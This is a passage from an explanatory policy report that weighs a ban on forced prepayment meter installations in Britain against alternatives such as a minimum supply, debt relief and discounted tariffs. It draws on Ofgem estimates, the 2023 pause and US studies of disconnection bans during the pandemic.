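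A full ban looks poor value on those terms, but most of the £384 million, like most of the cost of the category rules, is a transfer between customers. If only the extra administration counts as a cost, which Ofgem puts at £56 million, the ban would need to spare about 26,000 more households at the higher value to break even, plus enough to cover the extra energy they use. The £56 million is itself doubtful, because Ofgem says it assumed a 10% rise in the cost of managing debt for customers who pay on receipt of a bill, yet its total for all customers rises by 40%.

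The pause in 2023 was the closest Britain has come to a trial. Suppliers initially reported that it cost £25 million to £30 million a month, which would total less over a year than Ofgem's main estimate for a ban. Those figures cover only February and March, when bills were unusually high and every supplier had stopped at the same time. Suppliers were also asking Ofgem to let them recover the cost.

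Richard Winstone, an energy regulation expert quoted by the End Fuel Poverty Coalition, puts the cost of the pause at about £750 million, which customers paid through an addition to the price cap. At the monthly rate in the early returns, the pause would have taken 25 to 30 months to cost that much, but the first three suppliers got permission to resume after 11 months. The monthly cost may have grown, or the addition to the cap may have covered debts unrelated to the pause.

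Household energy debt kept rising after suppliers began to resume. In November 2026, Debt Justice put it at a record £5 billion on its campaign page *End Energy Debt* and expected it to reach £7 billion. The group's totals are inconsistent, because in August its *Write Off Energy Debt Now* had given £5.5 billion. Mark (2026), in *UK energy debt hits £5 billion*, cites an Energy UK figure of £3,485 for the average household in arrears. That is more than a year and a half of typical bills under the January 2027 price cap, which will raise a typical annual bill by 26% to £2,166.

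These totals cannot show what a ban does to debt, because prices changed at the same time. Comparing British Gas with three of its competitors would be a better test, because British Gas had still not restarted forced installations by May 2026, more than two years after the other three were allowed to. If the threat of a forced meter makes people pay, British Gas's unpaid debt should have grown faster than theirs over that period, after adjusting for differences in their customers. The national totals can't be used for this comparison because they combine all the suppliers.

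### What happened when American states stopped disconnections?

During the pandemic, 34 American states and the District of Columbia banned regulated electricity companies from disconnecting customers. The bans started and ended on different dates, so researchers could compare places that had a ban with places that didn't in the same month.

*Utility disconnection protections and the incidence of energy insecurity* (Memmott, Carley and colleagues, 2023) draws on four surveys of the same low-income households between spring 2020 and May 2021. Without a ban on disconnections, about 2.8% of households reported being disconnected in a given month. Under a mandatory ban, almost none did. The share of households going without essentials such as food or medical care to pay an energy bill was 10.6% without a ban and 8.1% with one. The surveys showed no clear change in how many people needed financial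 help with their bills.

The fall in disconnections is convincing because a ban controls disconnections directly. The survey also avoids a problem with utilities' records. According to RMI's *What Do We Know about Utility Shutoffs of Vulnerable Families during COVID-19?*, most utilities did not have to report their disconnections, so their records could not show whether the bans worked. The effect on food and medical care is less certain. Memmott and colleagues controlled for income, job loss and other household characteristics, but states that kept a ban for longer may also have been more generous in other ways.

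Jowers, Timmins and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Housing Precarity & the COVID-19 Pandemic* that local bans on disconnecting water or electricity reduced COVID-19 infections by 4.4% and deaths by 7.4%. They used daily data from 3,141 counties between March and November 2020 and compared counties in the same state and week, which removes the effect of statewide measures such as mask orders.

It does not remove the effect of other county policies. A county that banned disconnections may also have required masks or closed bars, and the listed controls do not include such measures. The estimates are also surprisingly large. Only about 3% of low-income households a month lost electricity where no ban applied, so for the estimates to be right, sparing those households must also have prevented many infections among their neighbours. Even if the estimates are right, part of the benefit came from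 keeping water running for handwashing during an epidemic, so they are weak evidence about the harm of losing heating in an ordinary winter.

Neither study shows that households ended up owing less. Jowers and colleagues note that most of the bans only delayed disconnection. According to the economist Steve Cicala, disconnections in Illinois in October 2020 were double their historical average, and deferred payment plans were triple theirs. Some of the increase came from the backlog from earlier months and some from the recession, but the averages do not separate the two.

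There is even less evidence on winter bans. When Memmott and colleagues added seasonal protections to their analysis, the results barely changed. But only eleven states had a seasonal ban that covered all regulated customers during the study, and in seven of those the pandemic ban was in force all season. That left four states where a winter ban could have made a visible difference.

### Who would stop paying, and who would pay instead?

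According to Mark, Chris O'Shea of Centrica told the BBC that some people cannot afford their energy and others choose not to pay. Both groups exist, but the water figures suggest that the second is small when bills are small, since companies still collect nearly all the money. The figures are a weaker guide to what people would do with an energy bill of more than £2,000.

A supplier that wants to pursue only the people who can pay still has to identify them, so a ban replaces one sorting problem with another, less dangerous one. If a supplier wrongly decides that the care worker can pay and starts a court claim, she faces a frightening letter and perhaps a damaged credit record, but she still has heating. Income is also easier to check than the risk that someone will stop topping up a meter while ill.

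Ofgem expected a ban to leave customers worse off because suppliers would use bailiffs much more. Water companies already collect debts this way. *Water arrears*, by the debt charity StepChange, lists the steps: a reminder, a final notice, phone calls, a debt collection agency, a county court judgment and then, if the customer misses the court-ordered payments, a bailiff. Unlike the prepayment process, this one lets the customer offer an amount they can afford before anyone comes to the door.

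Early evidence from the pause did not show a surge in court action. The suppliers that gave Ofgem a breakdown spent less on legal work and field visits and more on setting up payment plans. But they served only about a quarter of customers, and two months is barely long enough for a new debt claim to reach a bailiff. Under a permanent ban, suppliers would need rules about which households not to take to court, which would again require a definition of vulnerability.

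Other customers, including some who are poor, would pay for most of the unpaid debt. If the cost of a full ban were split among customers in the same proportions as the cost of the category rules, the group with low incomes, disabilities and fuel debt would pay about £25 a year instead of £4.64, and high earners who use little energy would pay about £20. This is a strong objection to funding a ban through energy bills, though taxpayers could pay instead.

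A ban on involuntary installation would still let households choose prepayment, which some prefer because it helps them budget. A bigger problem is that the ban would not help people who already have a prepayment meter. Most of the millions of self-disconnections recorded in 2022 happened to households it would not have helped. Water customers have stronger protection because the 1999 Act also forbids companies to limit a household's supply to make it pay.

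### Minimum supply, debt relief and cheaper energy

Three other policies would help without forbidding involuntary prepayment altogether. They differ in whether someone has to decide who qualifies.

| Policy | Does someone have to decide who qualifies? | What happens to a household that is wrongly left out? |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum supply for every home | Only if some homes get more than the minimum | It has some energy, but perhaps not enough |
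| Debt relief | Yes | It still owes the money |
| A lower tariff for poor households | Yes | It pays the full price |

With a minimum supply, a prepayment meter would keep providing a small amount of energy after the credit ran out. A minimum of £2 of energy a day, for example, would be a third of typical use at the January price cap. It would give the care worker, who uses nearly £5 a day, about two-fifths of her normal energy during her eight days of illness instead of none. She could keep the lights, the fridge and a small heater on for part of the day. If 100,000 households used the whole allowance all year and never repaid it, the cost would be £73 million.

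The same £2 would go less far in a draughty all-electric house, and it might not cover both running a ventilator and heating a bedroom. The government could raise the minimum for everyone, which would cost more, or only for households with greater needs, which it would have to identify. A household it missed would still be much safer than under the present system. Parliament rejected a minimum supply as a compromise for water when it prohibited restricted flow as well as disconnection.

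Only eligible households get debt relief. Ofgem's *Debt Relief Scheme Working Paper* (2025) proposed starting with people on means-tested benefits who had built up £100 or more of debt between April 2022 and March 2024 and were paying something towards their current energy. A later Ofgem announcement changed "£100 or more" to "more than £100", a small discrepancy like the one in its £200 debt trigger. The care worker would probably get no relief because she has a steady wage. Someone on benefits whose debts began in April 2024 would also get none.

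Ofgem first planned to launch the scheme in early 2026, but *Household energy debt write-off scheme planned for early next year* (Clarke, 2026) reports that it was still months away in October 2026. *2.4 Million Households Could Have Energy Debts Wiped*, a BriefTea news summary, reports that the scheme could now clear £2.47 billion of debt for up to 2.4 million households, an average of about £1,000 each. Pensioners and people on disability benefits could qualify, as well as those on means-tested benefits, but they would have to agree a plan for future bills.

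Citizens Advice Scotland's *Ofgem Debt Relief Scheme Phase 1* (2025) objects that such conditions will exclude many people in vulnerable situations, and proposes relief for anyone who has energy debt and receives a means-tested benefit. That would be simpler, but it still uses benefits as a proxy. Ofgem's *Debt Relief Scheme Impact Assessment* (2025) estimates that the poorest 30% of households hold about 60% of the eligible debt, so about 40% of the relief could go to households with higher incomes.

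The choice of data matters as well as the conditions. Ofgem considered using suppliers' records of who had received the Warm Home Discount. Consumer Scotland, a public body, warned that many Scots have to apply for the discount, so those who had missed it would miss the debt relief too. Ofgem switched to government benefit records, which removes that error, but its *Debt Relief Scheme* consultation made the launch depend on a new law letting suppliers use those records.

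The first phase would add £3.23 to £5.13 to a typical household's bills for one year. National Energy Action's *Clearing the Decks* (2026) argues for a larger, government-funded scheme, since existing debt already adds £50 to £70 a year to a typical household's bills. In its *Debt strategy update*, Ofgem does not expect widespread relief to become permanent. Without lower bills or higher incomes, many of the same households would soon be in debt again.

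A lower tariff for poor households would address that by reducing what they owe. If the six million households that receive the Warm Home Discount paid 20% less than the January price cap, each would save about £433, almost as much as the £443 increase that month. If the other 20 million households covered the cost, each would pay about £130 more. A family just above the income limit would pay about £563 a year more than a family just below it for the same energy. People who qualify can also miss out. Public Finance's *NAO tasks regulators to step us as energy debt soars* (2026) reports that millions of people do not get the help available with essential bills.

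The government chose a broader approach for the winter of 2026–27. According to HM Treasury's *20 million households to receive £100 payment* (2026), councils in England will pay £100 to up to 20 million households in the four lowest council tax bands, which are based on property value. The total, about £2 billion, would be enough to give six million households on means-tested benefits £333 each.

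Even this payment needs a second test, because a poor pensioner in a large house may be in too high a band to qualify, while a well-paid couple in a small flat gets the money automatically. The Treasury has therefore given councils a further £100 million for vulnerable households that the main scheme leaves out, and each council will write its own rules for who counts as vulnerable.
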